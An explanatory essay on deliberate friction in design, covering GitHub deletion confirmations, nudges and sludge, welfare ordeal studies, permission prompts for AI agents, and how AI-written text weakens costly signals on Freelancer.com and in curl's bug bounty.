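# Deliberate friction as a design tool in organisations, products and AI agent environments

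## What deliberate friction is

Deliberate friction is cost, delay or effort that a designer adds to an action while leaving the action available. For example, a user who wants to delete a repository (a project's files and their history) on GitHub, a code-sharing service, has to open the settings, scroll down to the "Danger Zone", press a delete button, confirm, acknowledge the effects, and type the repository's name before pressing the final button. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, typing the name verifies that this is the correct repository. Deletion permanently removes team permissions, and deleting a private repository also deletes its forks, the copies that others have made of it. Only some deleted repositories can be restored, and only within 90 days.

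Friction in this sense is any demand on a person's money, time, effort or attention that stands between wanting to act and acting. In GitHub's procedure, the warnings take attention, the typing takes effort, and the whole sequence takes a little time. The procedure doesn't charge money, but friction elsewhere often does, for instance through application fees and deposits. The choice among these demands matters because people differ in what they are short of. A fee that one applicant hardly notices may keep another away, while an afternoon in a queue may deter the first applicant but not the second.

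Friction is deliberate when someone adds or keeps it on purpose to improve the outcome. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, distinguish a speed bump from a branch that a storm has dropped on the road. Both may slow traffic, but only the bump was put there on purpose. Keeping friction can matter as much as adding it. People who keep a food diary tend to lose weight, and Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016), in *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, argue that the effort of making each entry is a key part of why. A wearable camera that recorded every meal automatically would collect the data but remove that effort.

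### Where the idea comes from

Several fields have contributed to the idea under different names, and *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) lists microboundaries, programmed inefficiencies, seamful design and slow design among them. Cox and colleagues argued for microboundaries in software design, where the usual advice is to remove obstacles. A microboundary is a small obstacle before an interaction that stops a person from rushing from one context to another. Cox and colleagues compare it to keeping a credit card in a block of ice, because the owner has to wait for the ice to melt before using the card and may reconsider the purchase. They suggest that the pause moves a person from fast, automatic thinking to slower, more deliberate thinking. Their paper argues from earlier studies, not a new experiment, and leaves open how much the effect would weaken as people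 got used to the prompt (habituation).

The terms nudge and sludge, explained below, come from behavioural economics. Management researchers have studied obstacles inside organisations, as in *The Friction Project* (2024) by Robert Sutton and Huggy Rao. The idea has recently spread to AI chatbot design, where *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes productive friction as deliberate constraints that introduce effort or interruption to support engagement, reflection, critical reasoning or the user's agency.

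Gould, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*, describe frictions as changes that make an interaction "more taxing in some way". They acknowledge that no clear definition exists and that it is unsettled whether a friction has to be effective to count as one. Defining deliberate friction by its purpose answers this, because a step that someone added to prevent mistakes then counts even if it fails to prevent any.

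### Bans, access restrictions, taxes, nudges and sludge

A ban removes the action altogether, so no amount of effort makes it possible. An organisation on GitHub, for example, can set a policy that stops even its owners and administrators from deleting repositories. The line between friction and a ban is less clear in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, for which Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots that each made the user work harder. One never gives an answer and replies only with questions that challenge the user's premises. Chen and Gero class it as friction, and the user can still write the text they wanted help with. But no effort will get an answer from that chatbot, so with respect to answers it is a ban.

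An access restriction depends on who is asking. Only owners and people with administrator rights can delete an organisation's repository on GitHub, and waiting does not help a contributor who lacks those rights. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to try to tell people from programs, is a borderline example because it delays a person by a few seconds but shuts out any program that cannot solve it. Frischmann and Benesch credit the legal scholar Mark Lemley with a related distinction. Some measures, such as age checks and sobriety checkpoints, impose friction on everyone in order to prohibit an activity for a few. Others delay people so that they reflect, and are not intended to stop a considered decision.

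A tax transfers money from the payer to the state, but nobody gains the ten seconds that a user spends waiting. Friction in time or effort is therefore more wasteful than a charge that deters equally well. *Cognitive Framework of Nudge and Sludge* mentions tobacco tax alongside graphic health warnings as a conventional way to deter smoking. To the extent that legislators set the rate to deter smoking, the tax is deliberate friction as well as a source of revenue.

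A nudge steers people towards a choice while leaving the others open. Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, describes the aim as wiser choices "without restricting any options", and Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, contrasts encouraging a choice with mandating it. Deliberate friction also leaves the options open, but it always makes an action harder, whereas many nudges make one easier, as automatic enrolment in a savings plan does. Some measures are both nudges and friction. Twitter at one time asked users who were about to share a link they had not opened whether they wanted to read it first, which steered them towards reading and added a step to sharing. The word "nudge" is also used loosely. *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy* (2026) argues that even Thaler and his co-author Cass Sunstein have not kept to their original definition.

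Sludge is friction that keeps people from what they want or are entitled to, without a benefit that justifies it. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, defines it as "excessive or unjustified frictions", and UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that lets people subscribe with one click but requires a phone call during limited hours to cancel. *Cognitive Framework of Nudge and Sludge* applies the word more broadly, to any intervention that deters an action by adding friction, which would make GitHub's typing box sludge. Sunstein's narrower usage is preferable because it separates whether a step adds friction from whether that friction is justified. Under his definition the typing box can be borderline, because it may stop a user who has opened the wrong project from deleting it, but is close to sludge for one who has to type forty names to delete forty empty test projects.

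Economists have an older term, transaction costs, for the costs of making and carrying out an exchange. *Sludge and transaction costs* (2021) proposes measuring sludge with methods from the research on these costs. Friction is the wider concept, as Frischmann and Benesch point out, because it also applies where there is no transaction, such as when people delete their own files.

### The jobs that friction can do

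Designers add friction for different reasons, and a step that does one job well may do nothing for another.

- It can select who acts. A fee or a long form turns away people who care little about the result, but those who get through may not have thought any harder.
- It can signal that the stakes are high, and a user may take in the signal and still go ahead at once.
- It can give people time to reconsider, which they may spend on something else: Cox and colleagues report that users turn to other tasks when a lockout, a period in which the system blocks the next step, lasts too long.
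- It can force thought. A question that tests whether a customer has understood a contract requires thinking and hardly any waiting, while a cooling-off period requires only the waiting.
- It can trigger a review by another person, who may catch an error even though the one who asked has thought less than usual, trusting the reviewer to look.
- It can slow a whole system. A rate limit, which caps how many actions an actor may take in a given time, holds down the total without changing anyone's mind about a single action.

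Even a very small step can serve more than one purpose, and observers may disagree about which one it serves. GitHub presents the typed name as a check on the target, while the tutorial site Linux Handbook says it gives users time to think about whether they want to delete at all. A user can pass GitHub's check by quickly typing the right name without reconsidering the deletion.

Chen and Gero collected 73 friction designs from 24 papers and grouped most of them by whether the interface asks the user for a contribution, restricts access to something, or changes what the system puts out. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, group frictions by motive: self-control, interrupting autopilot behaviour, prompting action, and the value of inefficient experiences. These schemes are useful for generating designs, but sorting by effect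 is better for judging them, because each purpose then has its own test. A friction meant for selection can be tested by measuring who drops out, and one meant for reconsideration by how many people change their minds. Added effort alone is weak evidence that a friction works. When 24 participants tried Chen and Gero's six chatbots on short writing tasks, every design raised the workload, the time taken and the sense of owning the text, but the effects on memory were uneven, and the same constraint could help or obstruct depending on the user's goals.

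### When a step is worth its cost

Sunstein (2019) holds that for sludge a form of cost-benefit analysis is essential, and the same analysis serves for friction that a designer means to defend. For a step that people meet each time they attempt an action, it comes down to one line:

net gain per attempt = q·s·H − (1 − q)·g·V − c

Here q is the share of attempts that are harmful, s is the share of harmful attempts that the step stops, and H is the harm each of those would have done. The middle term is the value lost when people abandon good attempts because of the step, where g is the share of good attempts abandoned and V is what each was worth. The last term, c, is the burden of the step itself, which falls on everyone, including those who were right to go ahead.

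As an invented example, suppose 2% of attempts are harmful, each harmful attempt would do $500 of damage, and the step stops half of them. The step also drives away 1% of the good attempts, worth $10 each, and costs 20 cents of a user's time. In 1,000 attempts, 20 are harmful and the step stops 10 of them. Now suppose only one attempt in 10,000 is harmful and everything else stays the same.

| Per 1,000 attempts | Harm prevented | Good attempts lost | Cost of the step | Net gain |
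|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% harmful | $5,000 | $98 | $200 | about +$4,700 |
| 0.01% harmful | $25 | $100 | $200 | about −$275 |

The step is equally effective at stopping harm in both rows, but the lower row has too little harm to justify it. With these figures, the step breaks even when about 0.12% of attempts are harmful, or roughly one in 830. This is the reason for placing friction selectively. In Speculative Friction's interview *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, Frischmann observes that towns put speed bumps on certain residential streets and not on highways, and that nobody argues for one every five yards.

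Changing other terms can also reverse the result. If an easy way to undo the action cut the harm from $500 to $20, the step would lose about $98 per 1,000 attempts even with 2% of them harmful. With the harm at $500 and the same 2% rate, habituation could lower s to about 3% before the step produced a net loss. The best designs burden harmful attempts more than good ones, so that s is high while g and c stay low. A speed bump does this to some extent, because the jolt grows with the speed of the car. But Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge that bumps may interfere with emergency vehicles, and an ambulance is a good attempt with a very large V that an average would not show.

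The rule counts only the attempts that a step stops, so a designer has to add separately any gain from people who still go ahead but do better. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of whom they affect.

### AI agents, tool calls and permission prompts

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. A surrounding program gives the model the task and a description of the available tools. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, for example to run a command or send a message, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Each action carried out this way is a tool call. With a permission prompt, the program pauses before a tool call, shows a person the proposed action and waits for them to approve or reject it.

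Deleting a repository shows what changes when software acts instead of a person. PSModule's *Remove-GitHubRepository* documents a command that lets a script delete a GitHub repository. The access restriction and the ban still hold, since the command requires administrator rights and fails with an error if the organisation forbids deletion. The command also requires the owner and the repository's name, but a script can fill these in without a person looking at them, and the documentation lists the request for confirmation as an optional switch. The friction on the web page depended on a person's attention, which a script using this command does not require.

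A permission prompt asks a person to review an action before an agent takes it. The prompt slows the agent down, but it works mainly by triggering that review, so it is only as useful as the review itself. The arithmetic of rare harm applies directly, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, almost all of them harmless. If every call requires a prompt, q is very low. A designer can raise q by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deletions and payments.

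## Effort and waiting as a way to select who acts

An agency that gives out money or medical care usually wants to reach the people who need it most, but it cannot observe need directly, and people can adjust or conceal their earnings and medical bills. It can respond by making the benefit tiresome to obtain, so that people who would gain little from it stay away. Economists call such a burden an ordeal when it has no use in itself. Eyal and Herlitz, introducing a symposium on the ethics of ordeals, give long waiting times, travel and form-filling as examples from health care. A fee would waste less, but in a programme for the poor it may keep out the people who need the help.

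### How a burden sorts applicants

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued for ordeals as part of a wider case about welfare programmes. In their example, one eligible person would gain 100 utiles (units of wellbeing) from a payment and another only 10. If a requirement lowers each person's wellbeing by 11 utiles, only the first has a reason to apply. Because applicants sort themselves, this can work even if nobody watches them queue, whereas a costly signal works through what observers conclude.

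The argument has three premises. People must know their own need, including what the benefit would be worth to them. The burden must be smaller than the benefit for the needy and larger than the benefit for everyone else, which is easier to arrange if the burden is no heavier for the needy than for others. And the gain from better selection must exceed the burden on applicants.

The effect of a burden depends heavily on who bears it. In an invented example with two applicants, the benefit is worth 100 to the needy applicant and 30 to the other.

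| Burden | Needy applicant's net gain | Other applicant's net gain | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | Both |
| 40 on each | 60 | −10 | Only the needy applicant |
| 110 on the needy, 20 on the other | −10 | 10 | Only the other applicant |

The selection works when both applicants face a burden of 40, but it reverses when the needy applicant faces 110 and the other faces 20. An agency that only counted applications could not tell these outcomes apart, because it would receive one application instead of two in either case. The selection works as long as the needy applicant's burden is below 100 and the other's is above 30, so the needy applicant could even face the higher burden, for example 60 against 40.

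A burden that selects the right applicant can still do more harm than good. Suppose the agency has money for two payments, which would give the needy applicant 100 units of benefit and the other applicant 30. If applying imposes a burden of 40, only the needy applicant applies, for a net gain of 60, and the agency has one payment left over. The burden is therefore worthwhile only if the agency can do more than 70 units of good with that money, for example by raising the needy applicant's payment. A burden of 31 would deter the other applicant just as well and lower the threshold to 61, so the best burden is the smallest one that still separates the two.

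Nichols and Zeckhauser use a numerical model to show how a restriction can even benefit the needy person who bears it. One person earns a wage of 1 and another a wage of 2, and the government can see their earnings but not their wages. If it pays too much to people with low earnings, the better-paid person will work less in order to claim. If the poorer person can earn as much as he likes, the largest payment that avoids this is 1.25. Now suppose the government pays only people who earn 3.6 or less, which is below what the poorer person would choose to earn. It can then raise the payment to 1.575, because the better-paid person would have to cut his work too much to gain by claiming. The poorer person works less than he would like, but the larger payment more than makes up for it, and his utility rises from 3.454 to 3.500. The better-paid person's utility falls by less, from 3.783 to 3.748.

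This restriction limits earnings, but the same reasoning supports queues and forms if the burden falls mainly on impostors, people who claim a benefit that the agency means for others. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that restrictions "must impose substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients". An equal burden of 11 utiles still works in their example because one person values the payment ten times as much as the other. But most people can use cash, so in a cash programme the values are often closer together and the burdens have to differ more.

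They suggest that hospital treatment can provide such a difference. An insurer that reimburses only hospital patients imposes little on people with great medical need, because most of them would choose the hospital anyway. But the rule can still be a heavy burden for some needy people, such as a girl they mention who had viral encephalitis and preferred to be at home. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, would cover her only if she stayed in hospital. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her.

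### What an application step added in Indonesia

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of enrolling households in a cash programme across 400 Indonesian villages. An application step improved selection, but a more demanding one did not improve it further. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016 has the same two main conclusions.

The programme paid households about $130 a year on average for six years and aimed at roughly the poorest 5% of the study population. The government decided who qualified using about 30 questions on matters such as the type of roof and whether the household had a motorbike. In 200 randomly chosen villages, officials followed the usual procedure of listing households that seemed likely to qualify, visiting them, and enrolling those that passed the test. In the other 200, households had to travel to a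 registration site, wait in line and answer the questions there. Officials then made home visits to check most of the households that passed. Applying cost a household about $1.70 on average in time and money.

Poorer households were much more likely to apply. The share applying was 61% at the 5th percentile of consumption, 39% at the median, 21% at the 75th percentile and 10% at the 95th. Beneficiaries in villages where households had to apply consumed 21% less per person than beneficiaries in villages where officials came to them. Controlling for each village's area reduced the gap to 11%, which was no longer statistically significant, but in a larger sample that included a follow-up survey the gap was 18% to 19% with or without those controls. Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% received the benefit in the villages that required applications and 7% in the others. In the better-off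 half of the population, which should have received nothing, the shares were 1% and 2.5%.

The rise from 7% to 16% more likely came from letting any household apply than from the burden, which could only discourage poor households from applying. Under the usual procedure, officials gave the full test to only about 35% of households and could overlook poor ones. Alatas and colleagues therefore also simulated a programme in which officials tested everyone. Compared with that programme, the application step seems to have left out more of the very poor, but it also let in fewer better-off households, and the beneficiaries were still poorer on average. So part of the improvement came from opening applications to every household, and the burden helped by discouraging better-off households from applying.

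Alatas and colleagues also tested a heavier burden by randomly varying the location of the registration site across the application villages. Households had to travel 1.83 km on average in some villages and 0.27 km in others. About 15% more households applied when the site was nearer, but the researchers detected no difference in how rich or poor the applicants were. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Distance may also fail to separate rich from poor because a better-off household may take the bus while a poor one walks, so an extra kilometre can be a greater burden for the poor household. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, similarly argues that an hour spent applying costs the rich more money but may reduce the wellbeing of the poor more.

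According to the model that Alatas and colleagues fitted to the data, better-off households stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the test, rather than because of the travel. A household with median consumption had only a 3.6% chance of qualifying if it applied, so even a small hassle could put it off. Local facilitators had helped people judge their chances at meetings where they explained that the programme was for the very poor and gave examples of the questions. The model also includes a general reluctance to apply, whatever its cause, worth about $8 on average. That is nearly five times the measured cost, in time and money, of the journey and the queue.

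Alatas and colleagues estimate that, for the same budget, the application procedure would reduce the poverty gap (how far people fall below the poverty line) by 29% to 41% more than the usual procedure, after counting the costs to unsuccessful applicants. This is good evidence for a small hassle followed by a reliable enough test, but much weaker evidence for hassle alone.

### Removing help, and adding it

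The evidence from the United States is less favourable. The Social Security Administration runs field offices that help people apply for disability benefits but do not make the medical decision. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied 118 office closures since 2000. The closures made applying harder, though the agency had not intended them to deter weak claims. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. The choice of offices to close was not random, but they found nothing that consistently predicted the timing of the closures.

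In the areas that lost their office, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. If the closures had mainly removed weak claims, the number of recipients would have fallen by less than the number of applications. Deshpande and Li's test for better selection is whether the share of applications that succeed goes up:

change in success rate = (1 + change in recipients) ÷ (1 + change in applications)

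Here the ratio is 0.84 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.93, so the success rate fell by roughly 7%. Applications that examiners would have approved were more likely to disappear than the rest.

Applications fell most among people with moderately severe conditions. They fell by 34% among people whom examiners tend to reject at first but whose claims succeed on appeal. The fall was 17% among people who qualify at the first attempt but whose condition might improve, and only about 3% among those whom examiners do not expect to improve. Among people who would never have qualified, it was about 5%. Applications also fell more among less educated people, by 14% for those who had not finished high school compared with 5% for college graduates.

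Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the drop in applications to the longer drive, so a designer who considered only the extra distance would have missed almost all of the effect. They attribute 54% to crowding at the remaining offices and 42% to other burdens of switching offices. The crowding also affected people whose own office had stayed open. In neighbouring areas, applications fell by 4.6% and the number of recipients fell by 9.3%.

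Deshpande and Li put the social cost of the closures at 5.4 times the benefit. That figure assumes the government's standard for who qualifies is correct. If only the most severely disabled people should receive benefits, the closures were a net gain, because they deterred many people with less severe disabilities. Data on who drops out cannot settle who should receive benefits.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested the effect of reducing friction in an application. They ran a randomised trial with about 30,000 people aged 60 and over in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, but had not enrolled. Some received a letter saying that they were likely to qualify, with a telephone number for applying. Others received nearly the same letter, but when they called, staff filled in the application with them and helped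 collect the documents. A control group received nothing. After nine months, 6% of the control group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent only the letter and 18% of those also offered help.

The letters brought in people who were less needy. SNAP pays less to people with higher net incomes, and the average monthly benefit was $146 for enrollees in the control group, $115 with the letter and $101 with the letter and help. These averages include people who would have enrolled anyway. If that group was the same in each arm, the additional enrollees received only about $80 a month. They had also been in better health. To this extent, the hassle had been keeping out people with less need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict.

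But the ordeal argument also requires that people who don't apply know what they are giving up. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's evidence is consistent with people underestimating what they would receive, and with needier people underestimating it by more. If so, the fact that someone didn't apply is poor evidence that the benefit is worth little to them. About 70% of the people who received a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did. The finding that easier applications attract less needy people applies only to those who respond to a letter, and a different kind of outreach might reach different people.

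### Why the studies disagree about who drops out

Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of effort involved. Nichols and Zeckhauser had in mind burdens such as lost time, which costs people with high earning power the most. Deshpande and Li show in an appendix that the same model gives the opposite result if the burden is mental effort that people with low earning power find harder. Disability claimants have to fill in detailed forms about their medication, treatment, work history and daily activities, with help from a field office. Indonesian applicants had to travel and wait, but then an interviewer asked them the questions. Losing help with forms plausibly hurts people with little education more than a walk to the village office does.

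The chances of success also differed. Better-off households in Indonesia could expect to fail the test, which gave them a reason to stay at home that poor households did not have. A disability applicant in the middle range of severity may also expect to be rejected at first, but then to win on appeal. Having to take this discouraging route to a valid claim may be why the middle group was so sensitive to an extra obstacle. Expecting to fail helps with selection only if the test correctly rejects the people who expect to fail.

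The American studies also looked at different people. Those who gave up when an office closed would otherwise have applied, many with help from its staff. The additional SNAP enrollees had not applied until a letter prompted them, and fewer than 3% of the whole study group had applied for or enrolled in the programme in the previous ten years. Making an application harder may not affect the same people as making it easier, so reversing the result of one does not reliably predict the result of the other.

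Finally, the researchers measured need differently. Deshpande and Li mainly measure whether applicants meet the official standard, while Finkelstein and Notowidigdo compare the income and health of people who mostly meet it already. Their letters hardly changed the success rate of applications, because officials rejected about a quarter in every group. Someone who thinks every eligible person has an equal claim to food assistance would therefore see 12 percentage points more enrolment with no loss of accuracy, while someone who wants to concentrate the money on the poorest would see worse selection.

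### Filters on editors and doctors

In a welfare programme, how much people want the benefit is at least related to how much they need it. A wiki, a website that its readers can edit, lacks this link because a good edit mostly benefits other readers. A visitor who notices a wrong date gains almost nothing by correcting it and may leave if the site asks for an account first, while a spammer who expects to profit may be willing to register. An ordeal such as registration therefore selects people for how much they want to edit, which is a poor guide to how good their edits will be.

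In their 2021 paper *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw compared activity on wikis before and after the wikis began requiring contributors to log in. The requirement deterred a good deal of low-quality editing, but most of the lost contributions were of higher quality. Only a few more people created accounts, and contributions from registered users also fell.

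A filter that stops a larger share of bad edits than of good ones can still block more good edits than bad ones if most edits are good. Suppose a wiki receives 800 good edits and 200 bad ones in a month, and an account requirement stops 30% of the good edits and 60% of the bad. The wiki loses 240 good edits and avoids 120 bad ones, so the requirement is worthwhile only if a bad edit does more than twice as much harm as a good edit does good. That is unlikely on a quiet wiki where a volunteer can restore the previous version in seconds, but it may well be true on a site where a bad edit could expose someone's home address.

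Prior authorisation separates the burden from the benefit in another way, because an insurer pays for certain of a patient's drugs only after the prescribing doctor has applied for approval. The requirement gives the insurer an application to review, and it also discourages doctors from applying. Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied the practice in the 2023 working paper *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, using the drug coverage of Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. Medicare assigns many low-income members to a default drug plan at random, and plans differ in which drugs they restrict, so similar patients face different rules.

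Patients used a drug less when their plan restricted it. Some took a related drug instead, while others took none. The restrictions saved money overall, because the plans' savings on drugs were larger than the estimated cost of the paperwork. Whether the restrictions improved care depends mainly on the patients who took nothing. If the drug would have done little for them, the restriction removed waste, but if they needed it, some of the saving came from treatment they missed. Insurers can see their savings more easily than any harm to their members' health.

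The doctor does the paperwork but the patient gets the drug, which weakens the ordeal argument further. The form selects for need only if doctors make more effort for patients who need the drug more, as many presumably do. But a clinic whose staff handle such forms every day can easily apply for a marginal case, while an overworked doctor may give up on a strong one.

### What a designer has to find out first

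Before adding effort as a filter, a designer needs to know whether the people who most want to act are the ones who should. If they are not, as with spammers on a wiki, requiring more effort will not improve the selection, however carefully the designer sets the amount. If they are, the designer needs to find out how hard the step is for different people in practice. This includes the effort of understanding a form and getting help with it, which a designer who is good with forms will tend to underestimate.

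Knowing how many people drop out is of little use without knowing who they are. A company that adds a long form to its grant scheme, for example, could give a random half of applicants a short version and compare the quality of the proposals from each half. It should compare the whole range of quality, because Deshpande and Li's figures for the most and least severe cases alone would have suggested that the closures did little damage. It is also worth testing more than one level of burden. If the heavier version loses applicants without changing the mix, as the longer journey apparently did in Indonesia, the lighter version is better. A small burden may be enough where a reliable check follows.

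A designer also has to find out whether the people who didn't act chose not to. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo left out the reminder postcard, which cost about 35 cents, for some of the people who received only a letter. Enrolment was 9% without the postcard and 11% with it. A reminder adds little for someone who has already weighed the benefit against the trouble and declined, so some of the people who had not enrolled had probably forgotten or never paid attention. Sending a similar reminder to people who abandon a form is a cheap way to learn whether the form is filtering out people with little need or people who were busy that week.

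Where a burden falls can matter as much as its size. Deshpande and Li estimated the net cost of closing each Social Security field office in the country. The offices the agency closed had a lower net cost than the average office, but a considerably higher one than the offices with the lowest net costs. If the agency had had these estimates beforehand, it could have closed the same number of offices with less harm.

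## What happens when AI makes a costly signal cheap

A written application can put people off applying, but it can also reveal something about the applicant. A freelancer who describes a client's project accurately and proposes a way to do it has probably read the advertisement and understood the work. Such an application is a costly signal, an act that reveals something about the actor because it would be harder for a different kind of actor. Unlike an ordeal, which works by putting people off, a signal works by informing the reader. AI that writes text can weaken both, because more people apply and the reader learns less from each application.

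### When a signal separates strong from weak

An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, but can see their education, which takes money, time and effort to get. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that education distinguishes applicants only if it takes more money, time or effort for the less productive ones. If it took the same for everyone, everyone would respond to the wage offer in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing from their education.

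In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some standard y*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay below the standard if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive ones meet it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. The employer can then tell the groups apart by their education, even though it adds nothing to anyone's output.

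Now suppose the signal is a tailored cover letter, y* is 1.5, and AI cuts the cost of writing by 90% for everyone.

| | Less productive worker gets | More productive worker gets | Who writes the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | 1 | 1 | |
| Letter, before AI | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more productive |
| Letter, with AI | 1.85 | 1.925 | Both |

Once both groups write the letter, the employer can't use it to tell them apart. If the groups are the same size, an applicant with a letter will produce 1.5 on average, which the employer would have guessed without reading it. The letter still takes the less productive worker twice as much effort, but the difference is now too small to change anyone's decision. The employer could in principle restore the separation by raising the standard to between 10 and 20, but there is a limit to how closely anyone can tailor a letter to a short advertisement.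 If the AI writes equally well for everyone and requires no effort from them, no standard will work.

Losing the signal does little harm in this example, because everyone still has a job and produces as much as before. The more productive workers would even gain, because they would earn the average wage of 1.5 instead of the 1.25 they kept after paying for the signal. The harm is greater when an employer has to choose whom to hire or a reader has to choose which messages to read.

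### Job applications on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where clients advertise small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and about 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. The paper compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals, and the marketplace's records show which proposals came from that tool.

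To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model compare each proposal with the advertisement and score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine criteria. Five criteria covered tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and four covered general quality, such as relevant experience and clear English. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal scored zero for it if less than 4% of the text had been changed from another proposal by the same worker. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the advertisement and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

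Even this small effort used to help workers considerably. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the price by $25.67, with reputation, country and time of arrival held constant. In the data from March 2024 onwards, a one-standard-deviation increase was equivalent to lowering the price by $14.85. This comparison understates the change because scores had become more spread out, so one standard deviation covered more points. The effect of each point on a worker's chances fell by almost two thirds.

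Clients had good reason to discount the proposals. Before ChatGPT, a given worker's proposals tended to score higher when they took longer, and hired workers whose proposals scored higher were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later data, the score no longer predicted a five-star result. Time spent on the application still did, but clients couldn't see it. Proposals from the marketplace's AI tool averaged 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and among these AI proposals, the ones that took the worker longer scored lower.

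Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found a similar change on the same marketplace using a simpler measure of tailoring, the keyword overlap between letter and advertisement. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and client replies weakened by 51%. They report that only 17% of letters came from the tool, although workers may also have used other AI models. Clients could not see which letters came from the tool, so a minority of AI-written letters could make them trust the rest less.

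### Who gets hired without the signal

These results show what clients responded to, but not whether clients hired less able people, because nobody observes ability directly. To estimate this, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the data from before ChatGPT. They assumed that effort is easier for abler workers, as Spence's condition requires, and inferred each worker's ability from their effort and price. They then simulated the same market with proposals that gave clients no information.

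In the simulation, clients hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. One reason is that abler workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when clients choose more on price. Average wages fall by 5% and the workers' total gain from the market by 4%. Clients end up about as well off as before, because they pay less for less able workers.

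The simulation models a larger change than the one that occurred, since clients still gave proposals some weight in 2024. It also holds everything else constant, whereas AI may have changed the jobs on offer and helped weaker workers do them. In the data, clients filled 3% fewer of their advertised jobs than before, and the completion rate fell by only 1%. Cui and colleagues found no evidence of an effect on overall matching or wages. The simulation predicts that hires would fall by only 1.5%, so it is compatible with a stable number of hires, but it fits less well with stable wages.

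The two papers differ on how easily clients can find other evidence. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Cui and colleagues think that credible alternatives, such as a record of past work, reduced the harm, and that markets without them could suffer more. This is plausible for established freelancers, but newcomers have no such record. The share of applications from people who had never been hired on the site rose from about one in eight before ChatGPT to one in five afterwards.

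### Bug reports, code and papers

Software projects have similarly relied on effort. A convincing report of a security flaw used to require some knowledge of the code, which made it hard to fake. The volunteers and staff who maintain curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, began paying for such reports in 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) that they had received 477 reports by October 2024 and confirmed about 15% as vulnerabilities. The old filter was far from perfect, as 65% of the reports described neither a vulnerability nor any other bug.

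*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025 about 20% of that year's submissions to curl were AI-written junk and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The maintainers therefore had to examine about 20 submissions to find one vulnerability, compared with about seven before. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that they received 20 more in the first weeks of 2026, none of which identified a vulnerability. Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying for vulnerability reports, to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched ones.

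In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's summary of the piece. The end of the payments was probably not the main cause, because many other projects saw the same improvement. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the improvement mainly to better AI tools.

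Better reports created a different problem, because they still took far less time to write than to check. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each one takes the maintainers hours or days to assess. The curl project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, according to the software company Pinggy. Since 26 October it has sent all but the most serious reports to its public issue list, where anyone can help. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the key maintainers were overloaded and that over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. In November a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, 44 of which Anthropic had rated as low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The effort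 of finding a flaw had kept the number of reports down as well as their quality up, and better AI restored only the quality.

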